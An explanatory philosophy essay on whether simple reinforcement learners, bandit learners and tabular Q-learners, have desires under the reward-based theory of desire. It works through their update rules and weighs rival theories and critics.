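# Do bandit learners and tabular Q-learners desire anything?

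## What a bandit learner and a tabular Q-learner do

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The reward is a number that the program receives after each action and uses to adjust its later choices. Two of the simplest such programs are the bandit learner and the tabular Q-learner, each of which takes only a few lines of code. The bandit learner works out which of several options brings the most reward, and the tabular Q-learner does the same where one choice leads to another.

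A theory about people and animals gives philosophers a reason to care about programs this small. Timothy Schroeder developed the reward-based theory of desire and later defended it with Nomy Arpaly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) summarizes it as the view that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Both programs learn from reward, so the theory raises the question of whether a program of a few lines can desire anything. Most proposed answers depend on what the programs compute and store, which can be explained with simple arithmetic.

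### Learning which lever pays

The bandit learner gets its name from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. Picture a row of levers, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. Pulling one has no effect on which levers are there next time or on what they pay. The learner keeps one number for each lever, Q(a), which is its current estimate of what lever a pays, and in the simplest version all these numbers start at zero. When the learner has pulled lever a and received reward r, it changes that lever's number by the following rule:

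Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the one on the left. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the old estimate.

If α = 0.1, the estimate starts at 0 and the lever pays 1 every time, the first pull produces an error of 1 and raises the estimate to 0.1. The second pull produces an error of 0.9, a tenth of which is 0.09, so the estimate rises to 0.19. The third pull raises it to 0.271. Each pull closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the estimate takes 22 pulls to pass 0.9. If the lever instead stopped paying after the second pull, the same rule would lower the estimate from 0.19 to 0.171 on the third. With a lever that pays irregularly, the estimate fluctuates around the average payout, and recent pulls count for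 more than old ones.

The rule specifies how the numbers change but not which lever to pull. A learner that always pulls the lever with the highest number can get stuck on a worse lever. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.2 every time, while the right lever gives 1 on half of its pulls and nothing on the rest. The learner happens to pull the right lever first and gets nothing, so that lever's number stays at 0. It then pulls the left lever, whose number rises to 0.02. The left lever now has the higher number, so the learner will pull it forever, although the right lever gives two and a half times as much reward on average.

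The usual remedy is exploration. On a small share of turns, say one in ten, the program ignores its table and picks a lever at random. This costs some reward, since many of the random pulls go to poor levers, but it keeps an unlucky first impression from becoming permanent. (The word suggests curiosity. In these programs a random number generator does the whole job.)

### Choices that lead to further choices

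The bandit rule breaks down when the payoff comes only after several steps. Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, traces the standard remedy to Chris Watkins's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, which introduced Q-learning. A tabular Q-learner keeps one number for each pair of situation and action. This number, the Q-value, is an estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking that action in that situation, with later reward counting for less. After each step the learner revises one entry:

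Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation the learner was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the situation it arrived in. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest table entry for any action a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The learning rate α works as before. If the action ends the episode, there is no next situation, so the term with γ drops out, leaving the bandit rule.

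The square brackets again contain the prediction error, which is now the reward received, plus a new term, the discounted estimate of future reward, minus the old entry. Oddly, the learner corrects one estimate with another, without waiting for the final result. The philosopher Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, explains this with a weather forecast. Someone who on Monday put the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 percent, and on Tuesday puts it at 60, can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday.

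An example with two rooms shows this. A learner starts in room A, where it can go on to room B or stop. Both actions bring a reward of 0, but stopping ends the episode. In room B the learner can only eat, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, all entries start at 0, and the learner goes on to B in each of four episodes.

| Run | Prediction error on going on from A | New value of going on | Prediction error on eating in B | New value of eating |
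|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.3375 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.938 |

In the first run, the entry for going on stays at 0 because the entry for eating is still 0 when the learner reaches B. Eating then raises its own entry to 0.5. In the second run, the entry for eating is therefore 0.5 when the learner reaches B. Discounted, this is 0.45, and half of that is added to the entry for going on, raising it to 0.225. The entry for stopping is still 0, so going on now has the higher value in room A, where the two were previously tied and the learner chose between them at random. With more runs, the value of eating approaches 1 and the value of going on approaches 0.9.

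The step from A to B has never produced a reward, so its value comes entirely from the entry for room B. A learner that used the plain bandit rule in room A would never move the value of going on from 0. The philosopher Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the process as credit for a reward passing back through the sequence of actions that led to it. A later reward can outweigh an earlier one. If stopping in A gave a reward of 0.5, a learner that explored enough would still end up going on, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. If γ were 0.4, it would end up stopping, even with the same rooms and rewards.

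The method can also be used with more than two rooms. According to Royal Holloway, the first rigorous proof that Q-learning converges dates from 1992. The learner's values settle on the correct ones if it keeps trying every action in every situation and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

The essayist Brian Tomasik published a short, complete Q-learning program on the website Reducing Suffering. It simulates a walk home along a pavement of ten squares, with steps to the left or right and a reward of 10 for reaching the last square. The table has twenty entries, one for each direction on each square. In Tomasik's sample run, the first trip took 109 steps and changed only one entry, the one for stepping right on the square next to home. Each later trip carried some value one square further back, reaching the start on the ninth trip. By the eighth trip, the program was getting home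 in nine steps, the fewest possible.

Tomasik named the variable that holds the prediction error "dopamine", after the brain chemical whose release many neuroscientists think carries a similar signal. The program would run the same way if the variable were named "x", which is a reason to be careful with all the psychological words that programmers use for parts of their code.

### Reward, value and prediction error

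Reward and value are easy to confuse in ordinary talk, and arguments about desire go wrong when people confuse them. Reward is the number that arrives after an action, while value is the estimate in the table. In room A, going on earns no reward, yet its value climbs towards 0.9. In Haas's everyday example, drinking a cup of coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding still has value as a step on the way to the coffee.

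Prediction error differs from both. After many runs, the learner still gets its reward of 1 for eating, but the error is almost zero because the table already holds the right value. In the second run, by contrast, going on brings no reward but an error of 0.45. The error is what changes the table, so a learner with accurate values can keep collecting reward indefinitely without learning anything more.

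Reward also gives a learner fairly little instruction. Butlin contrasts it with supervised learning, the method behind many programs that label photographs, in which the training data include the correct answer for each picture. A Q-learner never receives the correct answer for room A, which is to go on. Its update rule has to work from a reward of 0 and, one step later, a reward of 1.

In machine learning, "reward" means the number r, but in the reward-based theory of desire it means whatever a creature represents in a way that drives reward learning, such as food or the company of a friend. Haas points out that a researcher designs a program's reward to communicate what the program is to achieve. No one designs rewards for an animal in this way. When it tastes an apple, something in the animal has to turn that sensation into a reward. Haas adds that how brains do this is still actively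 debated.

### What the table leaves out

After two runs, the Q-learner's table contains three numbers: 0.225 for going on from A, 0 for stopping, and 0.75 for eating in B. It stores nothing else except fixed settings such as α and γ.

The table does not record what the reward was. The update used the number 1 in one subtraction and did not store it. The table would be identical whether the designer had attached that number to a drop of juice or to the click of a switch. It also contains no prediction of the next room. The update used the fact that the learner had arrived in B but did not store it, so the three entries are not enough to work out that going on from A leads to B.

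The program has no body either. "Eat" is a label for an output, and a few more lines of code return a 1 when the program produces it. The program also has nothing people would ordinarily call a feeling. It looks up numbers, compares them, adds and multiplies. Someone might hold that the right sort of arithmetic amounts to feeling, but that would take a separate argument. But on the reward-based theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a creature that by its nature could neither move nor feel might still have desires. It would have to represent what it desires, though, and it is much harder to say whether the program's three numbers represent food, or anything at all.

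The Q-learner is model-free because it chooses from stored values alone. A model-based learner chooses by predicting the consequences of its actions. In the two rooms, it would store that going on from A leads to B, that eating in B gives a reward of 1, and that stopping gives no reward. In A, it would use these facts to calculate a value of 0.9 for going on and 0 for stopping, and would go on. The two learners behave alike as long as nothing changes. Psychologists test which kind of learning an animal is using by making an outcome worthless and checking immediately whether the animal stops working for it.

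People seem to use both model-free and model-based learning. In his summary on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik associates model-free learning more with fast habits and gut feelings, and model-based learning with working out what each option is likely to bring. So whether a Q-learner desires anything may affect how we should describe some human behavior, though a human habit is part of a mind that contains much more.

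### A little vocabulary of desire

A desire ordinarily has several effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora desires tea, so she will typically make herself a cup, find the thought of tea pleasant, and notice her mind returning to it. A Q-learner has something like the first of these effects but nothing obviously like the other two. Philosophers disagree about which of the effects, if any, is essential to desire. On the most widely held theory, it is the disposition to act.

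An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means. The table does not record this distinction. Both entries are estimates of future reward in the same units, and nothing marks the 0.75 as the value of something desired for its own sake. In the two rooms, eating may be desired intrinsically and going on as a means to it, but finding an intrinsic desire in the program requires looking at where the reward comes in as well as at the stored values.

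A standing desire is one that a person has even while it has no effect. Ben may want new skates for months but hardly think of them on most days, and he still wants them while he is asleep. The nearest thing in a Q-learner is a table saved to disk with the machine switched off. The numbers in it will guide the next run, but they do nothing until then.

A reductio ad absurdum is an argument for rejecting a claim because something unacceptable follows from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* distinguishes three sorts of unacceptable consequence: a self-contradiction, a falsehood, and a mere implausibility or anomaly. Mathematicians rely on self-contradictions, which an opponent cannot accept. "This table of three numbers wants food" is strange but not self-contradictory. An objection to the reward-based theory based only on that strangeness will therefore persuade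 only those who find the sentence harder to believe than the theory.

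## The reward-based theory of desire and its verdict on the two learners

Schroeder set out the theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). According to the definition Haas quotes from the book, to have an intrinsic desire that P is to use the capacity to represent P, in perception or in thought, "to constitute P as a reward". P is a state of affairs, such as one's father being happy. Aversion has the same form, with punishment in place of reward. Arpaly and Schroeder gave a shorter version in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), in which to desire P intrinsically is to constitute P as a reward.

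The word "constitute" needs explaining here. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, quotes Arpaly and Schroeder's explanation that "what makes something a reward is that it triggers a specific sort of learning". On this account nothing is a reward in itself. A man's happiness is a reward for his daughter if her representing it helps to produce a signal that strengthens whatever she was just doing, but not for a stranger in whom it has no such effect. The blogger Neil the Ethical Werewolf (2005), a critic of the theory, quotes a shorter definition from Schroeder, in which a desire is a "representational capacity contributing to a reward or punishment signal".

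Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer with a more experienced partner. Juan sees his partner approach and takes a matching step back. His partner smiles, and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then the smile was a reward in the technical sense, and Juan becomes a little more likely to step back next time. It follows that Juan desired the smile in some sense, probably because it signified something he desires for its own sake, such as his partner's approval. A bandit learner goes through much of the same sequence when a lever returns more than the learner's estimate, with the obvious difference that it receives a 1 instead of seeing a smile.

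Juan still desires approval when he is asleep, so a desire cannot be a burst of learning. According to Schroeder, to desire something is to be "so organized" that representations of it, if they occur, will contribute to reward signals. Pober compares a desire to a light bulb that stays wired to its switch even when it is unlit.

On the reward-based theory, if a Q-learner desires anything, the desire lies in whatever turns an event into a reward of 1. It would be there before the first run, when every entry in the table is still 0. The Q-values are not desires, because they are products of learning.

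The idea goes back to Fred Dretske, who supervised Schroeder's dissertation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, which Schroeder wrote, Dretske argued in 1988 that desires determine which states of affairs will drive reward-based learning. On this view, water reinforces a thirsty rat's lever-pressing because the rat wants water. Dretske did not turn this into a complete theory of desire, but Schroeder did, by identifying a desire with whatever determines what reinforces. Someone who accepts only Dretske's claim can say that a desire determines what reinforces a rat, while a programmer's line of code determines what reinforces a Q-learner. Schroeder's theory makes it harder to deny on these grounds that the Q-learner has desires.

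### Finding desire by its effects

People don't learn the word "desire" by hearing about reinforcement learning, as the Stanford entry concedes, so the case for the theory rests on a method that Pober calls natural kindism. The method starts from the effects that people associate with desire, such as actions, feelings and shifts of attention, looks for a single thing in nature that causes them, and identifies desire with that thing. Haas quotes Schroeder and Arpaly's comparison with water. People identified water by its look and taste long before chemists found that it was H2O, and steam is H2O even though it has neither that look nor that taste. In the same way, the familiar effects of desire could help us find it without being part of what it is.

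The method can also fail to identify a single kind of state. Pober describes the philosopher Paul Griffiths's argument that "emotion" covers at least two kinds of state with very different bases in the brain, much as "jade" covers two minerals. Griffiths concluded that scientists should drop the term. Schroeder's theory avoids this result for desire only if desire's various effects have one cause.

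The comparison with water could support either answer about programs. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup, and most philosophers agree that it is not water. If the essence of desire is a particular circuit of brain cells, a program lacks that essence, as Putnam's liquid lacks the essence of water. If the essence is the job that the circuit does, a program could have it without the usual appearances, just as steam is water without looking like it. Defenders of the theory mostly take the second view. Pober defines the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation between them, and treats the brain circuit as the way mammals happen to carry this out. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, a 2019 undergraduate thesis at Brown University, argues that creatures with quite different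 machinery could constitute things as rewards.

### Why learning, and not action or pleasure

Schroeder proposes that the common cause is a group of midbrain cells that release dopamine into many other regions. These cells affect action, pleasure and learning, so he needs a reason to call learning the essence of desire and the other two only effects.

The Stanford entry challenges the action-based theory of desire with the case of a woman who is disposed to stutter but has no desire to. It also mentions desires that no action could serve, such as the desire that a committee decide in one's favor regardless of what one does. Tan adds a case of habit, in which Phong leaves the refrigerator door open whenever he is hungry and is annoyed to find hours later that the milk has gone bad. A defender of the action-based theory can reply that a stutter is not a real action and that desires no action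 could serve are only wishes. Tan fairly answers the point about wishes by noting that when someone discovers a wish could be fulfilled after all, their belief about the world seems to change while the attitude stays the same. Still, none of these cases favors the reward-based theory in particular, since a theory that identified desire with pleasure could accept them all.

Two experiments from 1991 are good evidence that wanting can occur without pleasure. In one, which Tan describes, heroin addicts in a hospital could earn further injections by pressing a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes. They did this for a dose of morphine so low that subjects got no pleasure from it and rated it worthless, but not for salt water. In the other, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat by electrically stimulating part of the brain. The rats ate without the tongue movements and paw-licking that normally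 go with enjoying food. Berridge describes such animals as wanting food without liking it. These results are weaker evidence that desire depends on learning, because an action-based theory would also count working for a drug and seeking food as desire.

The best-known evidence about learning itself comes from recordings of dopamine cells. Pober describes an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues (1992), in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, the cells fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells fired in a burst at the light and no longer did so at the juice. A prediction error behaves the same way, since it vanishes for a reward the learner fully expects and appears at the earliest sign that the reward is coming.

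Shaowen Bao and colleagues (2001) went beyond correlation by playing rats a tone and then stimulating their dopamine cells. The rats' hearing regions reorganized to process that tone better, but not when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there. This helps Schroeder because the dopamine changed the rats' hearing without their having to do anything, which suggests that its function is broader than producing behavior.

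The philosopher Carolyn Morillo had used the same method as Schroeder but concluded that pleasure and the release of dopamine are the same thing. The Stanford entry cites two findings against this view: rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting on that system. If so, pleasure is one of the reward system's usual effects rather than the release of dopamine itself.

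### What critics have made of the evidence

The review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls Schroeder's picture of learning and action well supported as a first approximation, but objects that the dopamine signal is less purely about reward than his theory requires. The signal also carries information about novelty and uncertainty, and in one study 14 percent of midbrain dopamine cells fired in response to unpleasant stimuli. Pober cites later work in which Berridge (2012) and Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) question whether the circuits Schroeder identified compute reward at all. Pober still considers the prediction-error model safe, but declines to say where in the brain desires are until that dispute is settled.

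Patients with severe Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine cells, can become unable to move voluntarily, even if they believe that moving would be best. Arpaly and Schroeder take this as evidence that desires are in the reward system. The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the evidence may show only that every desire needs dopamine to produce action, and that some desires, such as those that come from judging what would be best, may arise elsewhere. I see no easy answer to this, because Arpaly and Schroeder themselves deny that producing action is essential to desire.

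Another objection is that the argument may use "reward" in two senses. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* reconstructs the argument as follows. Reinforcement learning theory explains what reward is, and to be rewarded is to get something one desires, so the theory also explains what desire is. The first premise is about whatever reinforces behavior. The second uses "reward" in its ordinary sense, which the reviewer thinks applies only when someone deserves something or knowingly works for it. If these are different things, the conclusion does not follow.

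That gap is easy to overlook in a program, where "reward" is just the name of a number. The trouble with dopamine matters less directly. A program has no dopamine, so no discovery about midbrain cells could change whether the program fits the definition, but such a discovery could remove much of the reason for believing the definition.

### Testing four designs

The definition requires a learning signal of the right mathematical kind, a capacity to represent P, and a link by which representing P contributes to the signal. The following table applies these three conditions to four programs.

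| Design | Learning signal | Capacity to represent P | Link from representing P to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit learner handed a number | Yes | Only if the number itself represents something | Only if the number itself represents something |
| Q-learner handed a number | Yes | Possibly, in its record of the situation | Only through expected future reward |
| Q-learner that computes its reward from its record of the situation | Yes | Possibly, in the same record | Yes, if the record represents |
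| Actor-critic learner | Yes | Depends on what it records | Depends on where its reward comes from |

All four programs meet the theory's requirement for a learning signal. This was almost guaranteed, because the review of *Three Faces of Desire* notes that Schroeder leaves the exact nature of reward to mathematical theories of reinforcement learning, and these programs are what such theories describe. Even the bandit learner's prediction error strengthens or weakens a disposition.

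The bandit learner has difficulty meeting this requirement because it stores an estimate for each lever but no record of what came out of the machine. Only r itself could represent the payoff. If r represents a coin, the required link is also present, since r goes straight into the subtraction. If r is only an input from outside, the learner resembles Bao's rats, whose dopamine cells the experimenters stimulated directly. Those rats learned without having to represent anything as good.

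The Q-learner does a little better, because it records which room it is in and that record affects the learning signal, as when arriving in room B produced an error without any reward. But according to the same review, Schroeder also requires that the representation in an intrinsic desire keep its power to produce reward signals without depending on its association with other things. Room B affects the signal only through its association with eating. If eating stopped bringing a reward, the entry for eating would fall from run to run, and room B's contribution would fall with it.

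We could add one line to the Q-learner that sets r to 1 if the record shows room B and the action is eating. The learner's own record would then produce the reward, instead of something outside the learner, and would keep producing it whatever the table contains. If the record represents the learner's situation, this program of a few lines meets all three conditions, and the theory implies that it has an intrinsic desire to eat in room B.

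The table would fill with exactly the same numbers as before. The only change is that a line of code has moved from the environment into the learner, and engineers draw that boundary where it suits them. Haas notes that they often count even parts of an agent's body as environment. It would be odd if moving a line of code could create a desire. Schroeder's defenders can reply that in animals the boundary is not a matter of convenience. An animal has to turn tastes into rewards by itself, so it is built more like the Q-learner that computes its own reward.

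Whether the record represents anything is a harder question, and most of the dispute over tables is about this. According to Schroeder, one mark of a representation is that it can be wrong. A robot with a faulty sensor could record that it is in room B while standing in room A, and reward itself for eating in room B. No such mistake is possible in a pure simulation, where being in a room just means that the room variable has a certain value.

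An actor-critic learner has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. The prediction error adjusts the critic's estimates, which guide the actor. This arrangement can handle harder tasks, but it does not change the theory's verdict. An actor-critic learner has the same trouble as the Q-learner if it receives its reward as a bare number, and the same advantage if it computes its reward from its own records.

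Neither Schroeder nor Arpaly seems to have published a verdict on programs like these. Schroeder's *Curriculum Vitae*, which lists books, papers and talks up to 2021, contains no title about artificial learners. The closest statement is in the Stanford entry, where Schroeder discusses creatures that can neither move nor feel and writes that an organism could desire sunny days without feeling good about them or being moved to bring them about. That removes two reasons for excluding a Q-learner, but the theory still requires representation.

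### Tan's case for the actor-critic learner

Tan applies the theory to an actor-critic program that balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart. To show that such a program represents anything, Tan borrows a test from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A system must reliably produce some outcome in varying conditions, and must do so because of a stabilizing process such as natural selection or learning from feedback. It must also have internal states that correlate with relevant conditions in the world, and it must use those correlations. The trained program rights the pole whichever way it tips because it learned to do so from feedback. For the correlation, Tan cites the program's prediction error, which always matches the difference between actual and expected reward. Tan then argues that the reward signal, r, represents reward because it makes the program more likely to repeat actions that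 brought more reward than expected. Tan concludes that the program can plausibly have desires if the theory is right.

The argument about stability is persuasive, but the rest is weaker. The prediction error is certain to match that difference because the program calculates it by subtraction, so we learn from the match about two other numbers in the program but nothing yet about the pole. The theory also requires the learner to represent P, say that the pole is upright, and to treat that as a reward, not to represent reward itself. Arpaly and Schroeder, as Pober reads them, even deny that the brain's measure of received reward is a representation, because it determines how much reward is arriving and so cannot be wrong about it.

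Tan's own description of the program suggests a repair, because in it the critic computes r from a record of the pole's new position. If so, that record is what to examine, and the program belongs with the Q-learner that computes its own reward. But many reinforcement learners receive the score directly from their environment.

### Moving desire to expected reward

According to Haas's rival account, the valuational theory, to desire P is to attribute either reward or expected value to P, below the level of conscious thought. One advantage is that it covers instrumental desires, which Schroeder's theory deliberately leaves out. A bandit learner has an expected value for each lever, and a Q-learner has one for going on from room A. If a table entry amounts to attributing value, both learners have desires on this theory. Haas also suggests that philosophers may eventually do better to replace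 the notion of desire with reward and expected value. That would leave little to argue about here, since both learners have those by design.

Pober ties desire more strictly to expected reward, based on two examples. Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to please her host, and loves them. Homer's mouth waters at a candy bar he remembers from childhood, but it turns out to be far too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge desired frog legs all along and that Homer did not desire the candy. Its defenders can say that Marge desired a certain sort of taste and did not know that frog legs had it, but Pober thinks it is natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire and that Homer did want the candy.

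His main argument is that a desire is supposed to get us to act, so it has to be at work before we have the thing we want, and received reward comes too late for that. On the revised theory, to desire P is therefore to expect, through the reward system, that P will be rewarding. This expectation responds to cues for P, so a monkey desires juice if and only if its reward system responds to signs of juice.

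Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this option, arguing that predictions, unlike desires, are true or false. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, but differ in how one should respond if that content is false. If the day turns out gray, the believer should give up the belief, while the person with the desire should change the weather if he can. This seems right to me, and it means a prediction can at least be part of a desire.

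Pober's revision changes when the programs' desires would begin and end. Under the original theory, a Q-learner that computes its own reward would desire to eat before its first run, but under Pober's it would not until the entry for eating had risen above 0. After four runs that entry stands at 0.938. If the programmer then deleted the line that produces the reward, the desire would end at once under the original theory. The expectation would fall only to 0.469 after the next run, so the learner would be in Homer's position for a while.

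The revision also separates the two learners. A bandit learner's situation never changes, so no cue can raise its expectations before the reward arrives, and its only learning signal comes with the payoff. For a Q-learner, arriving in room B works much like the monkeys' light. But Pober also requires a real association between the cue and the thing desired, and a Q-learner's table connects room B only to an action and a number, with no prediction that food will follow. Read strictly, his theory excludes even the Q-learner that computes its own reward, and would favor a model-based learner, which stores what leads to what. Pober leaves open a looser reading, which a Q-learner might satisfy. He suggests in a footnote that a desire might get its content by being a keyhole of the right shape for P, without containing a representation of P.

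## The view that simple learners do have desires

A defender of the reward-based theory can accept that some simple learners have desires. If the Q-learner's record of its room represents that room, then a Q-learner that computes its own reward desires to eat in room B, and a few lines of code are enough for a desire. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) come close to this position in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They argue that, on the reward-based theory, a game program that learns from a human player's feedback has an intrinsic desire for positive feedback. They add that such a program has a mind only "in a minimal sense", which need not include consciousness, emotion or language.

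Altehenger and colleagues rely on more than the reward-based theory. Their main example is Tesber, an imaginary self-driving taxi whose goal is to maximize profit. On the action-based theory, Tesber desires profit because it tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way of making profit. Only the theory that desires are dispositions to feel counts against Tesber having desires, and Altehenger and colleagues think nobody knows enough about the physical basis of feeling to rule them out even on that theory. A Q-learner fits the action-based theory less well than Tesber does, because its table contains no prediction that going on from A leads to food. The case for desire in programs this small depends mostly on the reward-based theory.

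### Surprising members of a natural kind

Biologists class whales as mammals because of their ancestry and anatomy, though people once classed them as fish because of how they look and where they live. The oddness of a mammal with fins no longer counts against the classification. If desire is a natural kind, and its familiar effects are not part of its nature, the oddness of a program with desires might not count against the claim that it has them.

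Schroeder admits in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the result can be "hard to swallow", and offers people who share his view two ways to defend it. They can deny that our ordinary ideas about desire limit what a theory of desire may say, or they can argue that the ordinary idea of desire leaves its nature for science to discover, as the ordinary idea of water did. The second defense is easier to accept because it doesn't require anyone to give up what they meant by "desire".

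Arpaly and Schroeder count something as a natural kind if scientists find it useful for explaining, predicting and controlling psychological phenomena. Biologists classed whales as mammals on similar grounds, because the new grouping explained more than the old one. A grouping that includes both rats and Q-learners has a fair claim to pass Arpaly and Schroeder's test, because engineers and mathematicians developed much of the theory of reward learning for their own purposes, and neuroscientists then found that it described the activity of dopamine cells surprisingly well.

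A model can help explain something without being an example of it. A computer model of a storm helps forecasters but produces no rain. Defenders of the view can answer that learning is different, because a program that models reward learning does change its choices in response to reward, and so it learns. This seems right about learning, but it extends to desire only for someone who already thinks that desire is a kind of reward learning.

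The defense also depends on Arpaly and Schroeder's sharp separation between a desire and its effects. Pober prefers an older view that defines a mental state as the typical cause of certain effects. A sleeping or paralyzed person still has desires on this view, because states of that type usually cause action and feeling. But the line of code that rewards eating in room B never causes pleasure or a shift of attention in any Q-learner, so the case that the program has desires is weaker.

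### Desire without feeling

Much of the oddness of saying that a program wants to eat comes from imagining feelings such as hunger and the pleasure of a first bite. Schroeder excludes these from desire even in human beings. According to the review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that desires are never themselves conscious. The felt pull of wanting something is an effect of desire, so a Q-learner that feels nothing is not missing part of the desire itself. The definition also doesn't require a desirer to reflect on what it wants.

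This makes the verdict on the programs more consistent, though not necessarily more believable. The same reviewer objects that Schroeder treats a hungry child's desire for a roll as only instrumental. On Schroeder's account, the child intrinsically desires steady levels of blood sugar and other quantities that certain brain cells monitor. Compared with that, it is not especially strange for a program to desire an outcome its programmer has marked with a 1. But a reader who finds the account of the child absurd has a reason to doubt the theory regardless of what it implies about programs.

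### Value in brains and in programs

The natural-kind defense depends on a real likeness between the programs and the brain. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik uses a 2010 review by the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher to match parts of the brain to terms in the Q-learning rule. Cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode the learned values of actions, much as a Q-learner's table does. Signals from the tongue about sugar supply the reward. Dopamine cells broadcast the prediction error, which strengthens connections only among the cells involved in recent movements. Tomasik also quotes a more skeptical account, according to which only a few dopamine cells behave as the rule predicts and the brain may use simpler mechanisms.

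The philosopher Chandra Sripada builds a general account of human agency on this likeness in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025). De Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) describes valuationism as the view that simple, non-conceptual representations of expected value in the mind steer behavior. Sripada applies the idea to monetary, social and moral choices, and to attention, deliberation and bodily movement. If he is right, something like a Q-value helps steer almost everything people do.

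In his talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada says that an agent's reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each outcome brings, determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. If the reward function favors cheese over grapes and the agent knows where its actions lead, it can choose grapes only by mistake. The reward-based theory takes a similar view, locating an intrinsic desire in whatever turns an event into a reward.

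Sripada's *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making and Intersystem Competition* (2026) answers three objections to valuationism: that some processes produce action without using value, that different systems in the brain do not share one scale of value, and that people's choices shift with context in ways a single scale cannot explain. Sripada replies in part by distinguishing the values the brain uses to choose from those it uses to learn.

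Even if those answers succeed, the two-room learner is least like people in the respect that matters most for desire, which is the ability to come to find new things rewarding. Sripada thinks that people do this through attachment. For example, a child who enjoys time with Dad and friends and the sight of athletic skill comes to find the success of the Detroit Lions rewarding too. The two-room learner has no process that could make anything other than eating rewarding.

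De Font-Reaulx argues that reward signals in people are only evidence about a deeper quantity, which he calls basic value and which the mind tries to maximize, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. Someone who wants a donut can want it less as soon as they read that it contains 600 calories, without taking another bite. A standard Q-learner, however, learns from the same number it maximizes. If de Font-Reaulx is right, a Q-learner has something like our reward signal, but the signal isn't evidence about anything deeper. This difference doesn't refute the verdict that simple learners have desires, because Schroeder's definition requires only a learning signal with the right link to a representation. But it does suggest that these programs share less of human desire than their match with dopamine cells implies.

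### The thermostat as a precedent

The computer scientist McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He held that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Even an engineer who has a program's complete listing may be unable to observe its current state or simulate it fast enough, and describing the program's beliefs and goals may be the shortest way to state what the engineer knows.

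McCarthy also gave criteria for a good ascription. The beliefs should be consistent and change in sensible ways as the machine takes in information, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. When two ascriptions explained the behavior equally well, he preferred the one with fewer beliefs, so he ascribed none to stones. He ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

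John McCarthy did not think that ascribing beliefs to thermostats taught people much about them, since people already understand thermostats without it, and he admitted that he insisted on it partly to provoke. But he found it useful in his own house. When the upstairs was too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve.

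A bandit learner meets these criteria about as well as a thermostat does. Its beliefs are about how much reward each lever gives, and its goal is to get more reward. The benefit of describing it this way is again small, since anyone can read the table. McCarthy's best point about thermostats, that the same few beliefs fit ones with very different insides, also applies to bandit learners written in different programming languages.

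In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle calls McCarthy's claim his favorite among the exaggerated claims for computers. He recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy answered with the three beliefs. Searle's joke repeats McCarthy's position without arguing against it. It also leaves out the goal, which is the part closest to desire.

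In Searle's Chinese room argument, someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for matching symbols and produces convincing answers in Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. McCarthy can accept much of this, since he says we need not suppose that a thermostat understands the concept "too cold". Someone who thinks a Q-learner desires food can likewise deny that it understands food. But the program must still represent something for the learner to have a desire, and Searle's argument also challenges that, because the symbols in the room have meaning only for the people outside it.

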